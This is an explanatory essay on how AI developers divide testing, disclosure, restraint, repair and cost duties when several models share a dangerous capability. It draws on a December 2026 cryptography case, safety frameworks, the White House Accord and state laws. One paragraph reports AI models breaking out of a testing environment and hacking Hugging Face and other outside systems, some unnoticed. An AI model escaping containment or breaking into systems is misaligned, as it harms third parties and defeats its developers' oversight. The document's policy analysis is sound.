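# How AI developers divide responsibility for dangerous capabilities that more than one of them has

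## What makes a dangerous capability shared, and which duties follow

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm if people misused it or lost control of the model, such as finding ways to break widely used encryption. When one developer, meaning the company or group that trained a model, finds such a capability, other developers' models often have it too, or soon will. It is then unclear who should test for the capability, warn others, restrain the models, repair whatever is exposed and pay for the work. Few binding rules settle this between developers. Companies have made promises, mostly about their own models, and other people have made proposals. In early December 2026, a case in cryptography raised nearly all of these questions within a week.

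### The cryptography case of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on December 5, 2026. In the text that OpenAI posted, the companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models "in recent months." They said they had promptly told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but both companies were moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards that does not share the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027. Their earlier plans had put that move several years away.

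On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the US government's most sensitive systems, announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The NSA urged owners of national security systems to move to the new standards faster. Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance in a short statement, which The Journal's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reproduced. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid.

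On December 3 the New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that the request was made some weeks earlier and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gave a fuller account. He wrote that the private talks began in the summer and that Google, "to a lesser extent," had also reported unexpectedly fast progress. By his account, none of the companies had broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

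In their December 5 statement, the companies neither mentioned the request to pause nor announced a halt. They defended the testing, saying that it shows them what a model can do before they release it and that early discoveries give defenders time. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were ongoing. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

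The companies cited an essay published the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. She has a commercial interest in the field, which the essay discloses, as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepted caution about disclosure, since defenders may need time to assess a discovery and prepare for it, but opposed slowing the research itself. Part of her argument is that people come to trust cryptography because it survives open and hostile scrutiny, so less research leaves the defenses less tested. She also argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that if they spread, a slowdown restrains only those who agree to it. This second argument bears most directly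 on the NSA's request, and it depends on how other developers would acquire the capability.

### Parallel discovery and spread

A dangerous capability is shared when several developers' models have it or are likely to have it soon. This can happen through parallel discovery, in which developers reach the capability independently, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Neither company has said whether its researchers found the same weaknesses as the other's, but that matters little here because the shared capability is a model's ability to find weaknesses. If two or three companies developed this ability within months of one another, a fourth probably can too, so restraint by any one of them does little more than gain time.

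A capability can also spread from one developer to others. A thief may copy a model or the research done with it. A rival may use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. The developer may also release open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by China-based companies against American ones, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. In the cryptography case, VandeHei reported a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress.

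The officials and Goldwasser seem to disagree mainly about which of these routes is more likely. A pause makes sense if rivals would steal the capability, because nobody can steal results that do not exist. But if rivals would discover it themselves, a pause deprives defenders of their warning and gains them little. The separate discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly good evidence for Goldwasser's view about frontier developers. They are weaker evidence about developers a year or more behind, who may get the capability sooner through theft or distillation.

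A model's capability and a weakness it has found can each spread without the other. Someone who has a written account of the weakness may not need the model that found it. Even if the developer keeps that account secret, its customers can put the same question to the model again. To guard against both risks, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the findings and said they were adding safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized use to their commercial and internal models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

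### Five duties

The case called for five kinds of action. Testing means finding out whether a model has the capability. Telling means informing the people who can do something about it. Holding back means limiting a model, research with it, or publication. Repairing means fixing or replacing the systems that the capability puts at risk, and paying means bearing the cost. The duty holder is the party that a rule requires to act. In December 2026, most of those who acted had volunteered or been asked privately.

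The two companies did more about testing than about the other duties. Each tested its own models, as developers generally promise to do in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out their tests and safeguards. But nobody was responsible for finding out whether other developers' models could do the same things. The NSA comes closest to filling that role. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe top models for dangerous abilities, and reported that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It can hardly cover developers abroad, though, and the two companies themselves pointed out that American labs "are not the only research labs."

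The duty to tell falls most naturally on the finder, whoever first obtains evidence that a model has the capability. In this case, at least two finders each went to the government. The NSA then did part of the work of a coordinator, a body that receives such reports and passes them to those who must act. It briefed its British counterpart, and someone also briefed Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's security infrastructure. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the matter was urgent and that he could not yet give all the details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. No published rule determined who else was entitled to a warning, and the process looks improvised. Some versions of the industry text listed SpaceX as a signatory and others did not, which Elon Musk explained by saying he had been busy and had missed the request.

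Anthropic had handled a different set of results more openly a few days before. On November 30, it published theoretical papers on the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. The papers have no practical effect on current systems. Knodel (2026) reported in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic showed the results privately to several cryptographers in November, and that a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, issued an independent assessment when the papers came out. Rumors still spread ahead of the facts, which Knodel blamed on impatient commentators and others blamed on the secrecy. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the newsletter writer thezvi quoted Elliot Glazer as saying that those who kept the secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic.

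The review group also urged AI labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort each attempt had taken, though no developer had a clear duty to do so. Defenders would learn a good deal from this, since a failed attack is evidence of a system's strength, but attackers would learn from it too. Five days later OpenAI and Anthropic chose to withhold their methods and timelines for the undisclosed weaknesses. That may well have been right, but the companies and the government made the decision together, with no guaranteed role for the cryptographers who must judge the replacement standards.

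The two companies held back by limiting access to their findings and their models, and the NSA reportedly asked for a limit on the research. Its request had no announced end date, and there was no public way to check compliance. Because the request was secret, a company that stopped could not count on knowing whether its rivals had stopped too. A developer outside the talks would not have known that there was anything to hold back from.

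The December case differs most from an ordinary product flaw in how it can be repaired. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. HAWK had identifiable designers, who withdrew it the following day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. That decision must have been easier because HAWK was still only a candidate. The December weaknesses lie in mathematics that the companies say has always had them. No vendor owns that mathematics and no single update can correct it, so the work falls to everyone who runs an affected system. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* show that their timetables differ widely.

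| Whose systems | Date for the new standards | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027 | Company promise |
| New purchases for US national security systems | From January 1, 2027 | Government requirement |
| Google | 2029 | Company's own target |
| US federal government | 2030, formerly 2035 | Executive order |
| Large organizations in the UK | Plan by 2028, finish by 2035 | Official guidance |
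| Other organizations in the US | "As soon as possible" | Official and industry appeal |

Only the two US government entries are binding. The companies that know most about the weaknesses have set themselves the earliest deadline, which is some reason to think the later dates are too late. Delay also does harm before anyone mounts a working attack, because hostile groups already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, as Infosecurity Magazine reported from the NSA's advisory.

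Nobody accepted the duty to pay. The eight companies wrote that they were working to help organizations and governments make the change, but they named no sum. The NSA warned that equipment bought now without the new protections could need costly replacement, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, and the owner would bear that cost. Chris Hickman of the security vendor Keyfactor told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff. His firm has an interest in the migration, but his point is plausible. It is less clear who should pay instead. The finders did not create the weaknesses and helped the owners by reporting them, but models like theirs are the reason the owners have to hurry.

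### Two opposite errors

A rule for dividing these duties can fail in two opposite ways. One is that everyone waits because each party expects another to act. For example, a developer may assume that the government is checking its rivals, while the government assumes that developers would report any trouble themselves. This is most likely to happen with the duties that the cryptography case leaves open, above all testing other developers' models and paying for repairs at poorer organizations.

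The opposite error is for several parties to act at cross purposes, as happened in December 2026. The NSA reportedly wanted less research, while the companies regarded their testing as a service to defenders. In two statements on the same day, the government first described the discoveries as part of a "significant threat" and then as no "immediate and widespread threat." The two phrases are compatible, but few alarmed people read carefully enough to see that. Because the real discoveries were secret, some early coverage, including The Journal's, traced the official warning to Anthropic's published papers, which the companies later said were unrelated. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the end of the week. By then the companies and the government were coordinating their statements to calm people down.

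If a rule gives every developer the same duty, an omission by one matters less, but the developers may duplicate work, contradict one another in public or share a secret with too many people. Giving the duty to one party avoids this confusion, but then nobody else has a duty to act if that party fails to. A workable rule therefore needs a default for who acts when there is no other agreement, and a backup duty for a second party to act if the first does not.

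## The default: each developer answers for its own model

Unless developers agree otherwise, each one decides what would make its own model too dangerous, checks for it, and acts on what it finds. Nobody designed this default with shared dangerous capabilities in mind. It grew out of the safety frameworks that companies began to publish in September 2023, and governments have since built on it. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that tests AI models, came up with the idea of such frameworks, so it is not a neutral observer, but its comparison consists largely of the companies' own words.

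### From threshold to safeguard

A developer with a framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will add safeguards or stop. It tests its models against that threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and if so adds the safeguards. Outsiders may advise or help with the tests, but the developer makes each decision.

Companies derive their thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of how an AI model could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. Most companies worry about the same few dangers: help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

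Testing for biological risk is one example of the work involved. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, it ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps a novice. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. A company that wants to release its model has little commercial reason to keep trying. Seven of the twelve companies said they would test in a way that does not understate what a model can do.

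Deciding whether a model has met a threshold takes considerable judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a system card (a developer's published report on a model) dated November 9, 2026, the company wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met this threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a securities filing, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these statements can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. That seems right, but an outside tester with access only to the model could not have reached the filing's conclusion, because the evidence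 for it was in the company's plans and internal research.

Frameworks also differ in what they require once a model meets a threshold. OpenAI requires security controls during development and strong safeguards before release if a model reaches "High" capability. For a model that reaches "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. As of December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.

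Companies set different thresholds for the same danger. The table shows the level at which each of four companies says a model's help with biological weapons becomes a serious concern. It uses the policy versions that METR compared, and Anthropic has since replaced its version.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | They make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | No baseline in the definition |
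| OpenAI (version 2) | Novices with basic relevant training | They create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | People or groups with low to medium resources | More expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | They succeed at complex biological laboratory work | What frontier AI would "uniquely enable" |

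Suppose a model can coach a novice through making a dangerous agent but can't help spread it. It would meet OpenAI's definition but might well fall short of Anthropic's, which includes deploying the agent. Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, which is the size of a harm weighted by its probability. So two teams could run identical tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions if they disagreed about how many people would attempt an attack.

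The last column matters most when several models share a capability. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, so neither company can discount its own model's risk because a rival's model is equally dangerous. Meta's word "uniquely" is looser. On one reading, Meta could decide that its model falls below the threshold because someone else's model already offers the same help. Only the first developer to build a capability would then have to guard it.

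The default rule has had one real test with a shared capability, and it worked fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, saying it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence. In early August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for the same kind of danger. Each company ran its own tests and used its own definition, and all three reported the possible danger within about ten weeks. But all three had large safety teams and similar views of the danger, so their example is weak evidence about developers who lack either.

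### The White House Accord

The default rule got something close to an official statement on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) They wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduced much of the text.

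They then set out four layers of controls and audits for each company:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
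- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

All four layers sit within a single company, and even the outside auditor reports to that company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories chose no common auditor or testing method. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* added that companies need not publish their audit results. This is a limitation where capabilities are shared, because if an auditor finds that one company's model can do something alarming, the other five may never hear of it, and nobody outside can compare the companies' audits. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that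 companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but it has no legal force, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* gives the view of a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, whose job had included negotiating binding agreements with private firms. The official noted that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that they used "will" only for meeting regularly and establishing standards. The signatories also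 wrote that each of their companies is "committed to doing this," so the text is a little firmer than the criticism suggests, but it is still hard to say what would count as breaking the agreement.

On December 3 the companies accepted some deadlines. According to the White House's account of the meeting, carried in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines help because outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. It is less clear whether the six will share one minimum standard or each write its own.

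Some supporters of self-regulation also criticized the document. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered it in many ways a positive step, but complained that it left the government's role unclear and doubted that the arrangement could last. He thought the Federal Trade Commission could possibly enforce it, because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might be deceiving them. However, a regulator can only punish a company for breaking a promise if the promise was definite, so the choice between "should" and "will" matters here too.

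The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judged that the four commitments add little to what frontier companies had already promised, and that the regular meetings might prove more important, partly because competition law has made the companies wary of discussing safety together. The meetings could produce common thresholds, but some developers with their own frameworks would be absent. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos came to the White House but did not sign. No developer from outside the United States signed either.

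In one respect, the Accord is a step back from earlier promises. In July 2023, leading AI companies told the Biden administration that they would work toward sharing information about dangerous or emergent capabilities with one another and with governments. That commitment was also voluntary, and it was vague, but the four layers of 2026 include nothing similar.

### What the laws require, and of whom

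California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, made the previously voluntary safety framework a legal duty for large developers. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR, and must describe in it how it sets and assesses its thresholds. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer writes the framework itself and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rules but has much less power over one whose rules were lax from the start.

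New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In Europe the binding law is the AI Act, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with it. Under the Code, a company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. This is sensible because the company always has a next tier to watch for, although it still decides where that tier begins.

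| Rule | Status | Who receives reports | Deadline after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

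None of the three creates a duty toward rival developers. Developers report to a public authority, but no provision requires it to warn other companies whose models may have the same capability. A rival may learn something from the documents these rules make public, but by then the model is usually on the market. Congress has passed no comparable law, though bills are pending.

The deadlines also apply to incidents, and a dangerous capability alone is not one. Under SB 53, an incident generally means that harm has already happened. Even losing control of a model, or having its trained parameters stolen, counts only if someone is injured or killed as a result. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The cryptography discoveries of 2026 do not obviously fit, since as far as anyone has said, they hurt nobody and involved no such deception.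 California also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and a finding of that kind could appear there. An official who read two companies' summaries might notice that they had the same problem, but this would depend on how alert the official was and how much the companies chose to include.

SB 53 lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot argue that its model adds no danger because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. California has in effect sided with the fixed baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on this question.

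### For and against leaving each model to its developer

The best argument for the default is that a developer controls its own model and knows the most about it. Only the developer can retrain, restrict or shut down an unreleased model, and it needs no one else's agreement to do so. It is also often the only party able to notice trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* recounted how OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into several outside systems during tests that summer, and according to PYMNTS some of the organizations never noticed. A rule that relied on victims or rivals to report the problem would have failed in those cases.

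The default also makes it clear who is to blame. If an OpenAI model attacks someone during an OpenAI test, OpenAI is responsible. Jensen Huang of Nvidia took this position when he said that AI labs should answer for damage done by their rogue agents. Nvidia sells chips to those labs and would pay little under such a rule, but that doesn't make him wrong. A company that expects to pay for accidents has more reason to prevent them than one that can share the blame with competitors.

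In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments to internal controls and several layers of audit should make people more confident "that the technology each lab is building will work as intended." He also called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, so he does not seem to think that separate controls are enough.

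His argument covers only models that fail to "work as intended." It applies to the Hugging Face attack, in which models did what their developer had not meant them to do, but not to a model that finds a weakness in widely used encryption because someone asked it to, since that model is working as intended. Every developer could pass every audit under the Accord, and there could still be five models that break the same encryption.

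When several models have the same dangerous capability, the default leaves no developer responsible for the shared hazard. Each developer answers only for what its own model adds, which can be almost nothing for every one of them. Suppose three developers sell models that are equally good at helping an attacker, who needs only one. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the attacker would use one of the others. If all three reason this way, all three models stay on sale, although withdrawing them together would have stopped the attack.

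Mengesha (2026) made a broader version of this point in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha credited the frameworks with clear internal triggers and firm commitments to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But these control decisions within a single organization, and no developer acting alone can contain harms that arise from the system as a whole, such as a wave of cyberattacks. The policies can fail collectively even if every company follows its own fully. In a crisis, the companies would be discussing the important questions for the first time or guessing at one another's reasoning.

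Differences between thresholds make this worse. A developer with a strict definition may hold back a model while a competitor with a looser one releases something just as capable and wins the customers. The cautious developer then loses money without making anyone much safer. Several developers foresaw this when they wrote their frameworks and included exceptions for it.

### Adjustment clauses

An adjustment clause lets a developer loosen its safeguards when a rival does less. OpenAI's is the most exact. It appears in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the version that METR still listed in December of that year. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not put comparable safeguards in place, and OpenAI must be able to confirm this rigorously. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only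 on these conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Google DeepMind was less specific. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they do much less good if only one company adopts them. It added that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This sets no minimum for Google DeepMind's own safeguards and does not specify what kind of evidence about rivals would be enough.

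Under a footnote in Anthropic's older policy, version 2.2, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote left open how far Anthropic's safeguards might fall, whereas OpenAI promised to keep its own stronger than those of its worst rival.

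On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which reorganized the whole policy around this problem. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but dropped its commitment to pause when it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Some demanding measures became "industry-wide recommendations," including Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, which means protection against most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its nonbinding plans.

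The new policy also changed how Anthropic would respond to a competitor's release. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. By that account, the competitor's release is enough by itself, while OpenAI must also establish that the competitor's safeguards are worse. However, TIME reported that Anthropic also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, keeps the same basic division, with recommendations for the industry at the front and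 an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors."

### How far safeguards can fall

An invented example shows how much the conditions matter. Developers A, B and C have models with the same dangerous capability. A's safeguards are at level 5, B's at level 4 and C's at level 2, where a higher level means stronger safeguards.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 4 | 2 |
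| Each may match the lowest rival | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each must stay one level above the lowest rival | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The same rule, after C drops to 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If each developer may match the lowest, A and B can both drop to C's level of 2. If A and B must stay one level above their lowest rival, they stop at 3. Neither can use the other's cuts to justify going further, because C is still the lowest and has not moved. This floor prevents a spiral between the more careful companies, but they can still follow C down. When C drops to 1, A and B may drop to 2.

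The example assumes that A and B weaken their safeguards as far as the rule allows, which they might not do. It also requires a wider margin than OpenAI's actual clause, in which OpenAI promised only to remain "more protective" than the other developer, without saying by how much. On a finer scale, 2.1 would satisfy that clause. OpenAI's three conditions also don't require anyone to restore their safeguards later. If C went out of business, A and B could stay at 3 indefinitely, even though neither would have chosen that level without C.

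OpenAI's first condition could prevent all of this. OpenAI has promised not to go from 5 to 3 if doing so would meaningfully increase the overall risk, however careless C may be. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's own judgment of that risk. OpenAI must also confirm C's behavior, which is difficult, at least in theory, because companies keep many of their safeguards secret. But a developer under commercial pressure might persuade itself that a rival is doing less than it really is, and outsiders could not easily check while audits remain unpublished.

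Defenders of such clauses make two arguments. One is that a single developer's safeguards do little good once a rival has none. Suppose that three companies hold equally dangerous models, that a thief needs only one, and that each model has an independent 20 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If one company makes its model impossible to steal, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. But if the other two are so careless that each faces a 90 percent chance of theft, the same perfect security lowers the overall chance only from 99.2 to 99 percent. Such security is expensive and slows research, and in this second case it barely reduces the risk.

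This argument works for theft and for misuse by people who can easily switch models, but not for accidents. If a company's agent escapes from a test and attacks a hospital, a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the harm. A well-drafted clause would therefore allow adjustments only for harms for which rivals' models are substitutes. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could have that effect if the company applied it strictly.

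The other argument is about who leads the field. GovAI reported that Anthropic thought some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, since otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which would be bad for safety. Falling behind may indeed be bad for safety when a developer is more careful than the one that would replace it. But every developer tends to believe it is the more careful one, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will slow down.

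The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing its change openly and in advance, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view this will make coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. A company deciding whether to hold a model back has to guess whether its rivals will keep their word, and it now has an example of a careful rival that changed its mind. thezvi also found it odd that Anthropic should recommend measures for everyone without committing to them itself. If safety requires those measures, then anything less is insufficient by Anthropic's own account. Anthropic can reply that adopting them alone would also be insufficient, and for theft the arithmetic above supports this. The reply is weaker for a company at the front of the field,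 because a thief could not get an equally capable model elsewhere.

Mengesha objected to the clause in Anthropic's earlier policy for a different reason. Mengesha accepted that the clause was conditional and public, as good coordination between developers requires, but wrote that it "constitutes a relaxation of commitments rather than improving mitigation." Anthropic had said in advance that it would respond to a careless rival by being less careful itself. Mengesha also cited experiments in which people pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they do not know how large the fund must be, cooperation collapses even among those who want it to succeed, because each expects less from the others. An adjustment clause may well lead developers to expect less from each other too.

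The objection holds for the invented example. Neither version of the clause gives C any reason to leave level 2. C may even gain, since its low standard allows A and B to lower theirs, which makes C look less bad by comparison. A clause could also raise standards, with A promising to go from level 5 to 6 if B and C reach 5. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file advance plans for responding to a given emergency, with a financial penalty for those who failed to act. Of the promises described here, Anthropic's reported undertaking to match or surpass its competitors comes closest to a clause that raises standards. Such a promise would do the most good if C made it, but C has not.

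## Criteria for choosing who must act

Making each developer responsible for its own model is one way to decide who must act, and there are at least six others. The duty could fall on whoever controls access to the capability, can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, found the capability, profits from it, can best afford the work, or was at fault. Lawyers, economists and philosophers developed most of these criteria in debates about accidents, pollution and the failures of governments.

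The criteria often point to different parties. For example, suppose three developers (not the three in the example about adjustment clauses) have models with the same dangerous capability, and the expected harm is 100 units if nobody acts.

- Developer A found the capability in its own model. It can remove 20 units of harm at a cost of 4.
- Developer B has most of the users and can remove 60 units at a cost of 6. It does not know that its model has the capability.
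- Developer C has released open weights, so it has little influence left. It can remove 5 units at a cost of 10. It is also the richest of the three.

Costs and harms are measured in the same unit, and reductions in harm are additive. In the table, each developer with a duty takes the measure available to it and bears the cost itself. The last column adds the remaining harm to the cost of prevention, so lower is better. Doing nothing scores 100.

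| Criterion | Who must act, and what each pays | Harm removed while B is unaware | Harm removed once B knows | Remaining harm plus costs, once B knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built the model | A (4), B (6), C (10) | 25 | 85 | 35 |
| Controls access | A (4), B (6) | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| Prevents harm most cheaply | B (6) | 0 | 60 | 46 |
| Found the capability | A (4) | 20 | 20 | 84 |
| Profits most | B (6) | 0 | 60 | 46 |
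| Can best afford it | C (10) | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| Was at fault | A (4), and B (6) once it knows | 20 | 80 | 30 |

The best possible total is 30, which requires A and B to act and C to do nothing, because C's measure costs twice as much as the harm it removes. The example overstates the benefit of B's measure, since some of the attackers B blocks would move to C's open weights. Even if half the harm moved with them, B's measure would remove 30 units of harm at a cost of 6, for a net gain of 24, compared with 16 for A's measure.

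### The builder

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, proposed the polluter-pays principle in 1974 for the costs of preventing, controlling and compensating for pollution. Mintz-Woo (2023) sums up the intuition behind it in *Compensation Duties* as "You break it, you bought it." In the debate over climate change, the principle means that those who caused the problem should pay in proportion to their contribution, according to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*. For AI, it would mean that whoever builds a dangerous model deals with the danger. A developer that expects to bear the cost then has a reason to build something safer.

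AI policy mostly puts the duty to act on the company that develops the model, as the White House Accord and California's SB 53 both do. Many experts agree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median respondent held developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. The experts gave governance bodies similarly high ratings and users a moderate rating at most. But they rated developers as a group, so the survey doesn't show how several developers should divide the work.

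That is the criterion's main weakness when more than one developer has the capability. All three developers in the example built a model, so all three must act, including C, which spends 10 units to remove 5.

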